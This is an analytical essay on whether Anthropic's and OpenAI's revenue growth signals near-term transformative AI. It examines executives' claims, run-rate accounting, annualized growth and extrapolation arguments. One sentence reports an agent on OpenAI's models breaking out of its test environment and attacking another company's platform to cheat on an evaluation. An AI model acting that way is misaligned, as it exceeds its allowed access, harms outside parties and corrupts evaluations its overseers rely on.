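# Revenue growth as evidence for near-term transformative AI: the claims of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman

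## What Amodei and Altman have claimed

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build large AI models and sell access to them. Anthropic sells its Claude models mainly to businesses, while OpenAI is best known for ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use. Their chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, both say that AI will soon be able to outdo people at most intellectual work. Both also talk about their companies' revenue. Anthropic's grew roughly tenfold a year from 2023 through 2025, and Altman expects OpenAI's to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030.

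Amodei and Altman have each used revenue figures for several purposes, but seldom to support a date for very powerful AI. Neither has made an argument as strong as the one the two claims suggest when combined, which is that customers pay for AI because it does useful work, and what they pay multiplies every year, so AI will be doing a large share of the work in the economy within a few years.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It is defined by its effects, so a highly capable system that nobody put to use would not qualify. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is defined by ability. It is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary and Altman's is looser. Amodei avoids "AGI" and prefers "powerful AI", which he defines more strictly. AI's abilities affect the economy and society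 through diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households once it exists. Most of the revenue figures below are run rates, meaning recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in December has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it took in far less over the whole year.

### Amodei: fast, but not instant

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines powerful AI as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might also take much longer. He did not defend the date, and wrote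 instead about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

The growth discussed in Amodei's essay is economic growth, not growth in Anthropic's revenue. He described a "dream scenario" in which the developing world grows 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the natural spread of new technology, and added that this would not happen by default. In February 2026 he remembered the essay as saying that "the economy" might grow by 10-20% a year. That is a larger claim, because it includes rich economies, which cannot grow by catching up. Poor countries can grow fast by adopting what rich ones already have, as in the precedent he cited in 2024, East Asia, where several economies grew about 10% a year while catching up.

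Amodei brought revenue into his argument in July 2025, when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him why he expected powerful AI so much sooner than other people did. According to The Singju Post's (2025) transcript, he answered that people are bad at exponentials. Something that doubles every six months looks only one-sixteenth finished two years before it arrives. His examples were models' scores on the standard tests, which were approaching the maximum, and Anthropic's revenue, which had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to perhaps $4.5 billion by the day of the interview. He said two more years of such growth would take revenue well into the hundreds of billions.

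Amodei then said twice that he was not predicting it. He used revenue to illustrate how a quantity can look minor shortly before it becomes enormous. The example is more extreme than his own arithmetic suggests, because something that grows tenfold a year is one-hundredth of its eventual size two years earlier. But a small figure is misleading in this way only if the growth continues, and Amodei was open about his doubts on that. He put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 or 25%. He also said that the technology was easier to predict than when companies would spend a given amount on it, and that he always expects the business side to slow down.

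Later in the same conversation, Kantrowitz asked how Anthropic, having raised a little under $20 billion, could compete with companies worth trillions. Amodei repeated the revenue figures and said they spoke for themselves. He thus used the tenfold growth in one interview both to illustrate exponentials and to argue for Anthropic as a business. The $4.5 billion was a run rate, which Big Technology, Kantrowitz's publication, traced from $1.4 billion in March 2025 through $3 billion in May.

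Anthropic gave its investors lower projections than tenfold annual growth would imply. According to Fortune, the company said in August 2025 that it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2028. A run rate that climbed smoothly from $10 billion to $100 billion during 2026 would yield about $39 billion that year. The same pace through the end of 2028 would yield nearly $4 trillion in 2028.

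Amodei gave his fullest account in February 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what he was seeing that made powerful AI one year away and not ten. Amodei cited scaling, the steady improvement that comes from training models with more computing power and data, which he had first noticed in 2019. He also cited coding, where a computer can check the answer, and signs that skill on checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are harder to check, such as writing a novel. On that basis he was 90% confident of powerful AI within ten years. He called one to three years "a hunch", with odds of about 50/50. He did not bring up revenue in his answer, although the question was a natural moment to do so.

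Amodei brought up the tenfold curve a little later, after Patel observed that AI now writes a great deal of code and yet the world has not seen a flood of new software. He placed himself between two views that he admitted to caricaturing, one in which AI takes forever to spread through the economy and another in which AI improves itself and humanity is building structures around the sun almost at once. As evidence against both, he cited Anthropic's revenue, which had grown from zero to $100 million, then to $1 billion, then to $9-10 billion at the end of 2025, with another few billion added in January 2026 alone. That is too fast for the first view and too slow for the second. He described one exponential for what the models can do and another, "downstream" of it, for their diffusion into the economy, and the revenue figures are evidence about diffusion.

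Patel was not satisfied and raised a good objection. He said people blame diffusion whenever a model can't do something. An AI can read a company's entire internal chat in minutes, and a firm can copy one it has already vetted, so AI workers should be far easier to take on than human ones. Yet firms routinely go to the trouble of hiring humans, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year. If firms adopt AI more slowly than they hire people, perhaps it is not yet as useful as an employee.

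Amodei replied that individual developers and young startups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, many months before large enterprises do, although the product is identical and just as easy to install. A large company has to clear it with lawyers and security staff, and its leaders have to explain the expense to managers two levels down, who must then roll it out to 3,000 developers. Since every customer gets the same model, differences in the model's ability cannot explain why some adopt it later. Some of the delay is therefore organizational, but the example does not show how much. Patel could accept it and still hold that most of the gap between AI revenue and human wages reflects things that AI cannot do.

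Amodei also appealed to revenue in an exchange about whether AI makes programmers faster. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but got less done. Amodei answered that the gain was unambiguous inside Anthropic, because a company struggling to sustain tenfold revenue growth has no time for tools that merely feel productive. This is weak evidence, since plenty of companies under severe commercial pressure have misjudged their own tools. He also gave a modest estimate of the gain, a total speed-up of 15-20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

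Amodei said that revenue cannot keep growing at this rate forever because GDP is only so large, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat during 2026. He rejected the suggestion that AGI had in effect arrived and customers had yet to notice, saying, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." If a country of geniuses existed, he said, everyone in Washington would know. But he found it hard to see how the AI industry could fail to reach trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. Even in his slow scenario, revenue climbs to the low hundreds of billions by 2028, powerful AI arrives that year, and revenue reaches the trillions two years later.

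In that scenario, powerful AI comes first and trillions in revenue follow. Amodei infers revenue from capability, whereas predicting the date of transformative AI from revenue growth reverses that inference. He is also much less sure about the revenue than about the capability, as Fortune (2026) noted the day after the interview. He thinks the revenue might take one year, two, or at a stretch five to arrive once powerful AI exists, so he would not buy computing power on the assumption that tenfold growth would continue. When Patel told him that this seemed compatible with trillions being ten years off, Amodei replied, "That's just not my view."

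Anthropic's growth had accelerated by spring. At a developer conference on 6 May 2026, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter "if you were to annualize it" (CEOInterviews, *Dario Amodei on company growth*, 2026). Annualized growth is the multiple by which revenue would grow in a year if a shorter period's growth repeated. In a June interview with Bloomberg, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he explained that the actual increase in revenue that quarter was slightly more than threefold, and that three to the fourth power is about 80.

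The description of the May talk on the CEOInterviews page blurs this distinction by calling the growth 80-fold "year-on-year", which would mean revenue was eighty times what it had been twelve months before. The run rate in March 2025 was $1.4 billion, and eighty times that is $112 billion, but VentureBeat put the actual run rate at $30 billion.

Amodei used the number to explain why Anthropic had run short of computing power, not to make a forecast. The company had planned for growth of up to tenfold but got growth that he called "too hard to handle" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to the summary on CEOInterviews, he told Bloomberg that the pace would not continue. In that interview he did take credit for one financial forecast, which he had extrapolated from a financial trend. He said he had watched the line on the graph for some time and concluded that Anthropic would overtake its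 rivals in revenue and valuation at about this point.

### Altman: value that pays for data centers

Altman writes less about revenue in his essays than about value. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he first defines AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields, a definition he admits is weak. He then makes three claims about the economics of AI that together amount to an argument for spending.

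Altman begins with the claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step up in intelligence therefore requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, so steady progress means exponentially growing spending. No business can sustain that unless the value of each step also multiplies. Altman writes that the socioeconomic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that it grows faster than exponentially, and concludes that he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

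Altman's conclusion follows if value grows super-exponentially with intelligence. Suppose instead that value grew only exponentially, as e^(kI) for some constant k. Since I is log R, value would then grow as R^k, and ever larger investments would pay off only if k were greater than one. With k at one-half, a hundredfold increase in spending would bring a tenfold increase in value. Growth faster than any exponential would eventually outpace spending whatever the constants are. The argument therefore depends on the claim of super-exponential growth, for which Altman offers no evidence. He gives no revenue figure and no estimate of how much more valuable one generation of models was than the one before.

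Revenue would be an awkward test of the claim anyway. Altman also says that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. At that rate, a company selling the same ability must sell about ten times as much each year to keep its revenue constant. He compares AI to the transistor, whose benefits spread so widely that hardly anyone thinks about transistor companies. If AI follows that pattern, it could transform the economy while the firms that make it collect only a small part of the gain.

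Four months later, Altman declared in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. As signs, he pointed to systems smarter than people in many ways, agents that do real cognitive work, and scientists who report being two or three times more productive. He brought up money when describing self-reinforcing loops: AI helps with AI research, robots will one day build robots, and "economic value creation has started a flywheel of compounding infrastructure buildout". Here revenue is a cause of progress, because it pays for the data centers that run the next models. This is a more modest idea than treating revenue as a sign of how far AI has come, since the flywheel would need only revenue, or the expectation of it, whatever customers were buying.

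Altman's revenue figures date from November 2025, when OpenAI was facing questions about how it could afford its infrastructure deals, which Fortune put at more than $1 trillion. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected to end the year with a run rate above $20 billion and to reach hundreds of billions by 2030. In an interview around that time, he suggested that it might reach $100 billion as early as 2027. That would require fivefold growth in at most two years, or about 2.2 times a year, which is extraordinary for a company of that size but far below Anthropic's tenfold annual growth. He gave these figures to show that OpenAI could pay its bills. They don't indicate when AGI will arrive, and he did not claim that they do.

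Altman gave no figures for his boldest claim about timing. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told the Relentless podcast in July 2026, referring to the moment when machine intelligence overtakes humanity. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) discusses the remark alongside an incident from the week before, in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and attacked another company's platform to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told the reporter that this did not amount to a singularity, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI was able to shut it down. The disagreement was about what AI systems can do and who controls them, and neither Altman nor Jackson cited sales as evidence.

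### The speakers' interest

Both men gain when people believe that AI revenue will keep multiplying. Investors valued Anthropic at $61 billion in July 2025, and less than a year later a Bloomberg interviewer spoke of nearly $1 trillion. Investors pay such prices for the growth they expect, not for current income, and Amodei is a co-founder of Anthropic as well as its chief executive. Altman's company, OpenAI, has commitments far larger than its revenue, and it can meet them only if sales multiply or if lenders and investors keep believing that they will. Amodei raised the problem himself in 2024. He wrote that AI companies that dwell on the benefits of AI can come across as propagandists, and that too much "talking your book" (a trader's term for praising what one already owns) is bad for the soul.

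None of this makes the argument from revenue wrong. Whether tenfold growth is good evidence that transformative AI is near doesn't depend on who cites it, and outsiders such as Patel can examine the reasoning without trusting anybody. Several of Amodei's statements also don't fit a simple sales pitch. He gives a one-in-four or one-in-five chance of a stall, says the curve has to bend, and flatly denies that AGI is here. He deserves only limited credit for these statements, since an executive can also please investors by promising little and delivering more. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that he will say whatever makes the curve look best.

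Self-interest is a bigger problem for the figures, because the speaker chooses which ones to quote. He can cite a run rate or the money received, and he can measure growth over a year or over the company's best quarter ever. "Eighty-fold" and "a bit more than threefold" both describe Anthropic's growth in the same three months, but only the eighty-fold figure made headlines.

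## How fast revenue has grown, and how it is measured

Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past period under accounting rules. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic recognized $16.96 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI recognized about $10 billion, almost three times as much. But both companies grew by a little under 50% from the previous quarter. That was a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, which had grown 144% the quarter before, and a recovery for OpenAI, which had grown 18%.

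Anthropic's quarterly figures are the most reliable available, because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 (The Straits Times 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*), so its quarterly results come from people who heard investor calls or saw documents. *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* (The Next Web) covers the first half of 2026, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina 2026) covers the third quarter.

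Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, collects the run rates from company statements and press leaks. Its article *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds the two companies' run rates together. All amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Run rate: Anthropic | Run rate: OpenAI | Run rate: both (Epoch) | Recognized: Anthropic | Recognized: OpenAI |
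|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 | – | – |
| End of 2024 | 1 | about 5.5 | 6.5 | – | – |
| Q2 2025 | 3 (May) | – | – | 0.79 | – |
| Q3 2025 | 4.5 (July) | 13 (August) | – | 1.38 | – |
| End of 2025 | 9 | 21 | 30 | 4.6 (full year) | – |
| Q1 2026 | 30 | 25 (April) | 55 (end of March) | 4.73 | 5.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 47 (May) | – | – | 11.56 | 6.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 65 (end of July), 71 (end of September) | over 40 (mid-August), 50 (end of September) | 105 (August) | 16.96 | 10 |
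| October 2026 | 81 | – | – | – | – |

Run rate and annual revenue are easy to confuse. Semafor gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $21 billion, but that figure only makes sense as a run rate, since OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of that year was about $3.3 billion. The two measures can differ widely even when both are accurate. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was just under $4.6 billion (Mills 2026, *Scoop*), because most of that year's customers arrived late in the year.

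### How a tripling becomes "80x"

If revenue grows by a factor of g over m months, the annualized multiple is g^(12/m). The exponent is 4 for a quarter and 12 for a month.

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.555 billion in the second and $16.956 billion in the third. It grew by a factor of 2.443 in the second quarter and 1.467 in the third. Annualized growth, the factor by which revenue would multiply if it grew at the same rate for four quarters, therefore fell from about 36x (2.443^4) to about 4.6x (1.467^4). Growth over the same quarter a year earlier fell much less, from nearly 15x to a little over 12x.

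These numbers are consistent because the multiple over a year is the product of the last four quarterly multiples, so it still includes the boom of early 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same months in 2025. Given the total for 2025, Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter of that year must have been about $2 billion. The four quarterly multiples are then roughly 1.5, 2.3, 2.4 and 1.5. On these figures, Anthropic grew about as fast in the third quarter of 2026 as it had at the end of 2025, and much faster in the two quarters in between.

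The tripling behind Amodei's 80-fold figure seems to refer to the run rate, because recognized revenue grew only about 2.3-fold that quarter, which annualizes to roughly 30x. The run rate reached about $30 billion, from a starting point that Amodei had put at $9-10 billion. Its annualized growth depends heavily on where in that range it started, and is 81x from $10 billion but 123x from $9 billion.

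Annualizing a quarter's growth multiple means raising it to the fourth power, which magnifies any error. If the quarterly multiple is 10% too high, the annualized one is 46% too high. The same error in a single month's multiple more than triples the annualized result. Anthropic's run rate rose about 9% over August and September together, which annualizes to 1.7x. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it rose 14% in October alone, which annualizes to nearly 5x, but the difference doesn't mean that Anthropic's prospects tripled in a month.

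### What the figures count

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplying a month of subscription fees by 12, and adding the results. Willison (2026) quoted this definition in May from Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, and Ehsan found the same method in the company's filing. An extra $100 million of usage-based sales in those 28 days therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, even if those sales don't recur.

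Anthropic cautions investors that the figure is not a forecast, that holidays can affect it, and that it may include sales to customers the company later finds have broken its rules. It also warns that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that usage dips in the third quarter. If so, part of October's jump was a seasonal rebound, but it is hard to separate seasonal changes from growth when a company's sales multiply every year.

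The two companies also record sales made through cloud platforms differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $30. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $30 expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only the $70 it receives. Accounting professor Francine McKenna explained to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that both methods comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which party controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic's method raises its reported revenue but does not change its growth rate as long as cloud platforms account for a steady share of its sales. If that share rises, Anthropic will appear to grow faster than it would under OpenAI's method.

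The difference may be large enough to decide which company is bigger. In late September Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion, and nine days later that it was $50 billion. Mills's sources said the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's sales to match Anthropic's method. If the conversion was right, the two companies had almost the same run rate at the end of September. But *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) relays a report that a single investor estimated the $70 billion after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate had grown 70% in three months. Adding 70% to August's $40 billion would give $68 billion, though nobody has confirmed that this was the calculation.

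Anthropic was also catching up with a larger rival, and a company that wins customers from a competitor can grow much faster than the market. You and Bye therefore prefer the combined run rate, which grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, a pace of 7.5-fold a year.

The combined figure reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it counts the full price of Anthropic's sales and only part of the price of OpenAI's. In the example above, a customer who switches from OpenAI to Anthropic and spends the same amount raises the total by $30.

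OpenAI and Anthropic's combined recognized revenue was $10.4 billion, $18.3 billion and $27.0 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. It grew 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third, or 9.4x and 4.8x annualized, so OpenAI's recovery did not make up for Anthropic's slowdown. In August, You and Bye had already noticed signs of slower combined growth. The combined run rate had nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again.

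### OpenAI's $40 billion in August

OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is equivalent to $26.8 billion a year. The press reported a run rate of over $40 billion for mid-August, about 50% higher. According to Dina's October article, one reason for the gap is that the run rate included OpenAI's income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Azure cloud customers, although that income had stopped around April, when the companies changed their agreement.

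Growth over the summer probably accounts for most of the gap. If the run rate rose 70% from the end of June to the end of September and reached $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion, which fits the second quarter's revenue. If it grew steadily, it would have passed $38 billion in mid-August, and revenue for the quarter would have been about $9.7 billion, close to the $10 billion figure OpenAI gave investors. In that case, the August figure was only a few billion dollars too high.

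But the run rate may not have climbed steadily. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's revenue from business customers grew 32% in July alone, after it launched new models. With growth that fast early on, the run rate could have passed $40 billion by mid-August with little or no help from Azure. The reports don't give the size of the Azure component or explain why it was included four months after it ended, so it is unclear how much of the $40 billion was real. Epoch's $105 billion is uncertain for the same reason, because it includes the $40 billion. The loss of the Azure income may also have made demand for OpenAI's products look weaker in the second quarter than it was.

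### Forecasts and outcomes

Amodei guessed in February 2026 that growth would slow somewhat during the year. It sped up for two quarters and then slowed, but the annual figures may hardly show the slowdown, so whether he was right about the year as a whole is still open. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in ten months, and two more months like October would take it past $100 billion, more than ten times its level at the start of the year. Recognized revenue could also come close to matching its twelvefold growth in 2025. To do so, Anthropic needs about $55 billion for the year, including $22 billion in the fourth quarter. It would book about $20 billion that quarter if sales merely held at their late October level.

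Anthropic's own projections for 2026 were much too low. The company met its target of a $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 and aimed for up to $26 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic targets gigantic $26 billion in revenue by the end of 2026* called the projections "nothing if not ambitious" and reported doubts about where the money would come from. Anthropic passed $26 billion around the start of April, and by the end of October its run rate was about three times that amount.

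OpenAI's revenue growth has been uneven. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that if OpenAI kept growing at 3.2x a year from August, its run rate would exceed $20 billion by December, which proved correct. The same analysis shows that growth had slowed abruptly at the start of 2024, from 13.8x a year for most of 2023 to 3.2x. In April 2026 Semafor calculated that the run rate of about $25 billion implied growth of 19% for the year, and mentioned other projections of 43%. The run rate doubled in the next five months. Dina reported in October that OpenAI now expects a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of December, which would require growth of about 40% in one quarter.

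Epoch AI projected when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's by fitting a constant growth rate to each company, 10x a year for Anthropic and 3.4x for OpenAI. Both fits were nearly perfect. They put the crossing in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. The reported run rates crossed around the start of April 2026, at between $25 billion and $30 billion. That was inside the interval but months earlier than projected, because Anthropic grew faster than its trend and OpenAI grew more slowly. On a like-for-like basis the crossing came later, perhaps by a few weeks if the investors' $70 billion figure was about right.

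Epoch also tried a version in which Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7x a year from July 2025. A standard statistical test favored this version by seven to one, and it predicted the crossing for December 2026. The slowdown was probably real, judging by Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025. But growth sped up again almost immediately, so this forecast was less accurate than the simple one.

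## Whether the growth rate or the level of revenue is the better signal

In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion, which was very large for two young companies but small next to a world economy that produces more than $100 trillion a year. The whole generative AI market, then approaching $200 billion, was about one-thousandth of the world economy by You and Bye's estimate. A sceptic can reasonably object that a technology with so little revenue relative to the economy cannot be close to transforming it.

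The usual answer is the one Amodei gave Kantrowitz: a quantity that multiplies every year does not stay small for long. If growth holds steady, the time it takes to reach a target is

years = ln(target ÷ current revenue) ÷ ln(yearly multiple)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from $105 billion, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly multiple | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion | Years to $100 trillion | Years saved if revenue were already twice as high |
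|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| 2x | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.5x | 5.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.25x | 10.1 | 20.4 | 30.7 | 3.1 |

The growth rate matters much more than the current level of revenue for estimating when revenue will reach $10 trillion. If revenue grows 3x a year, having twice as much today would bring that date forward by less than eight months. A drop in growth from 3x to 1.5x would push it back by seven years. Disputes over accounting hardly matter, because whether OpenAI's run rate in September was $50 billion or $70 billion changes the date by less than two months at 3x growth.

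But the formula assumes that the multiple never changes, and a growth rate is much less stable than a level. If Anthropic's recognized revenue kept growing at its pace in the second quarter of 2026, it would reach $10 trillion a year in about 18 months. The same calculation for the third quarter gives more than three years, even though revenue had risen by almost half in between.

### From revenue to a date

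The simplest version of the argument extends the trend until AI revenue is as large as the economy. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, starts from revenue of about $20 billion a year in December 2025. If revenue grows 4.1x a year, it passes $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The starting figure was low, since You and Bye put the two largest companies alone at $30 billion by the end of 2025. Correcting it brings the date forward by only three or four months.

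The forecasters gave this method some weight. They admitted there is "something silly" about it, because every earlier technology industry that grew this fast eventually levelled off, but AI might be an exception because it could in principle do any kind of work. They based their main model on AI capabilities instead, partly because revenue trends change so often and it is unclear how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

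You and Bye calculate that revenue growing 3x a year would reach the size of the world economy in about six years. They call this extrapolation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. They use it to show what is at stake, since either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy.

The target could be smaller than the whole economy. Suppose that automating all the work people can do remotely would be worth $20 trillion a year, and that AI companies would keep a tenth of that value. Full automation of remote work would then bring them about $2 trillion in annual revenue. If revenue starts at $20 billion in 2025 and triples every year, it reaches $2 trillion in a little over four years, in late 2029. If it starts at the actual $105 billion of August 2026 and grows at the same rate, it reaches $2 trillion in the spring of 2029. The one-tenth share is a guess, but fast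 growth makes it matter less. If AI companies kept half the value, the target would be $10 trillion and revenue would reach it about 18 months later.

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, has set out a bolder argument, which he takes seriously without being sure of it. It has two premises:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may continue to do so.
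2. When AGI arrives, the leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year.

If its revenue grew tenfold each year, Anthropic would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates. Larsen defines AGI as the point at which AI research would slow down more if the AIs disappeared than if the human researchers did. He doubts that tenfold growth will last, though he can imagine it lasting until AGI. He is more comfortable with the revenue range than with almost any other yardstick, because revenue tracks what AI does in the real world, while it is very hard to say which benchmark score or amount of computing power corresponds to AGI.

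The precision of Larsen's two-year window comes entirely from the growth rate. The top of his revenue range is a hundred times the bottom, so revenue would have to grow tenfold a year to get from one end to the other in two years. Anthropic may well reach $100 billion on schedule, as its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. If it then grew at the third quarter's annualized pace of 4.6x, it would reach $10 trillion at the end of 2029. At 3x a year, it would take until early 2031.

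Extrapolating from Anthropic alone also assumes that it will far outgrow OpenAI, its closest rival. If OpenAI kept growing at 3.4x a year, the rate Epoch AI fitted to its past growth, its run rate would be about $825 billion at the end of 2028, when Anthropic's would be $10 trillion. Larsen's argument therefore requires a much stronger claim than that the industry will keep growing.

### How much revenue would imply AGI

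The lower end of Larsen's range, $100 billion, is hard to defend as a sign of transformative AI. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota more than $300 billion, and neither is transforming the world. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of Walmart's revenue goes to its suppliers, and its customers would otherwise have bought their groceries elsewhere. Still, $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world economy.

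Larsen rules out anything lower mainly because AGI during 2026 seemed unlikely to him, which is a judgment about timing rather than revenue. A better reason for starting the range so low is that AGI in his sense could arrive before customers have had time to pay for it, since an AI that does most of the work of AI research might be useful inside the laboratory first. Similarly, in Amodei's slow scenario, powerful AI arrives while revenue is in the low hundreds of billions. But in that case one could not tell from revenue that AGI had arrived, because a much less capable system could also bring in $100 billion.

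The inference is more natural at the upper end. To earn $10 trillion, close to a tenth of world output, a company would have to sell AI to almost every industry, and any serious weakness in its models would shut it out of some of them. Larsen adds that the whole AI industry would by then equal 50-100% of today's world economy, which seems too high. Anthropic had about a third of the generative AI market in the summer of 2026. If a company with that share earned $10 trillion, the industry would earn about $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world economy.

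AI might earn that much without being AGI. The world already spends trillions on engineering, medicine and law, so a model that outdid nearly every professional in those fields might be worth a great deal even if it wrote bad novels and could not run a company. AI might also remain unable to do skilled manual work. That would not count against its being AGI, which concerns cognitive work, but it would make it harder for AI revenue to approach the size of the whole economy.

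Even today's models might earn trillions if they had a decade to spread. Similarly, You and Bye expect that if the two companies' combined revenue passes $300 billion by August 2027 and the models then stop improving, AI will still become a trillion-dollar industry as more people adopt what already exists.

However, a company that earned $10 trillion by 2029 could not have relied on slow adoption. Somebody would have to build products around the models, and customers would have to reorganize their work or lose out to newer firms that had. It is difficult to see how this could happen in three years unless the AI could do a professional's job with very little adaptation.

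This is a good reply, but it changes the premise, because the sign of AGI is now $10 trillion in revenue by a certain date. If revenue grows 3x a year, the combined revenue of the industry's two leaders would reach $10 trillion in late 2030, which still leaves little time to get there without AGI. At 1.5x a year, it would reach that level in late 2037, when slightly better versions of today's models might be enough. Slower growth therefore delays the revenue and also makes it weaker evidence of AGI once it comes.

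### The puppy objection

A parody of Larsen's argument starts with a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. If he keeps growing at this rate, he will soon be bigger than Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books. No normal dog grows that big, so the puppy must be a mutant.

The serious objection is that the argument is circular. If a company can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, the revenue cannot be more probable than AGI. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of AGI by 2028 must think there is at most a 5% chance of $10 trillion in revenue by 2028, however steadily revenue has grown so far. Telling this person that AGI is coming because the revenue is coming assumes what they doubt.

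One answer to the puppy comparison is that people know how big dogs get, but nobody knows of a similar limit for AI, which could in principle do all the work that humans do. This doesn't address the circularity. Dropping the word "AGI" does, leaving the claim that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if growth continues at the present rate. This is a conditional forecast that doesn't establish whether the growth will continue.

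Past growth can still count as evidence, to the extent that it was more likely to happen if transformative AI is near than if it is far off. Someone who starts with a 10% probability that transformative AI is near, and judges that the growth so far was twice as likely if it is, should move to about 18%. For the puppy, the ratio of the two likelihoods is one, since ordinary puppies also double in size in a few weeks. For AI the ratio is surely higher, because technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double in a year, but people disagree about how much higher.

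Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, thinks plausible extensions of the revenue trend are perhaps the most direct evidence that AI will account for much of the economy in ten years. He thinks the burden of proof is on people who expect growth to slow dramatically. He rejects the suggestion that the revenue is hype, because hype better explains what investors pay for shares than what people pay for a tool they use every day.

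Yarrow Bouchard objected, in a comment on Schubert's essay, that an investment bubble or a set of useful but narrow tools could produce the same revenue. We know that an accelerating car will not eventually pass the speed of light because we understand cars, and we could not learn this from a chart of its speed. Bouchard is right that a trend needs an explanation before anyone extends it a hundredfold, and narrow tools are a serious alternative explanation. But people who predict that the trend will stop also need to explain why.

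Josh You replied to Bouchard that Anthropic's growth strongly suggests that transformative AI is imminent but doesn't prove it. He also thought the growth had ruled out AI being merely another advance like the internet or smartphones, whose leading companies earn about $1 trillion a year. This second claim goes too far because it still rests on extrapolation. Three months later, Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about a tenth of that $1 trillion. Revenue growth is evidence of how fast AI is becoming useful to paying customers, but it isn't separate proof that AGI is coming.

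### Economists who expect modest growth

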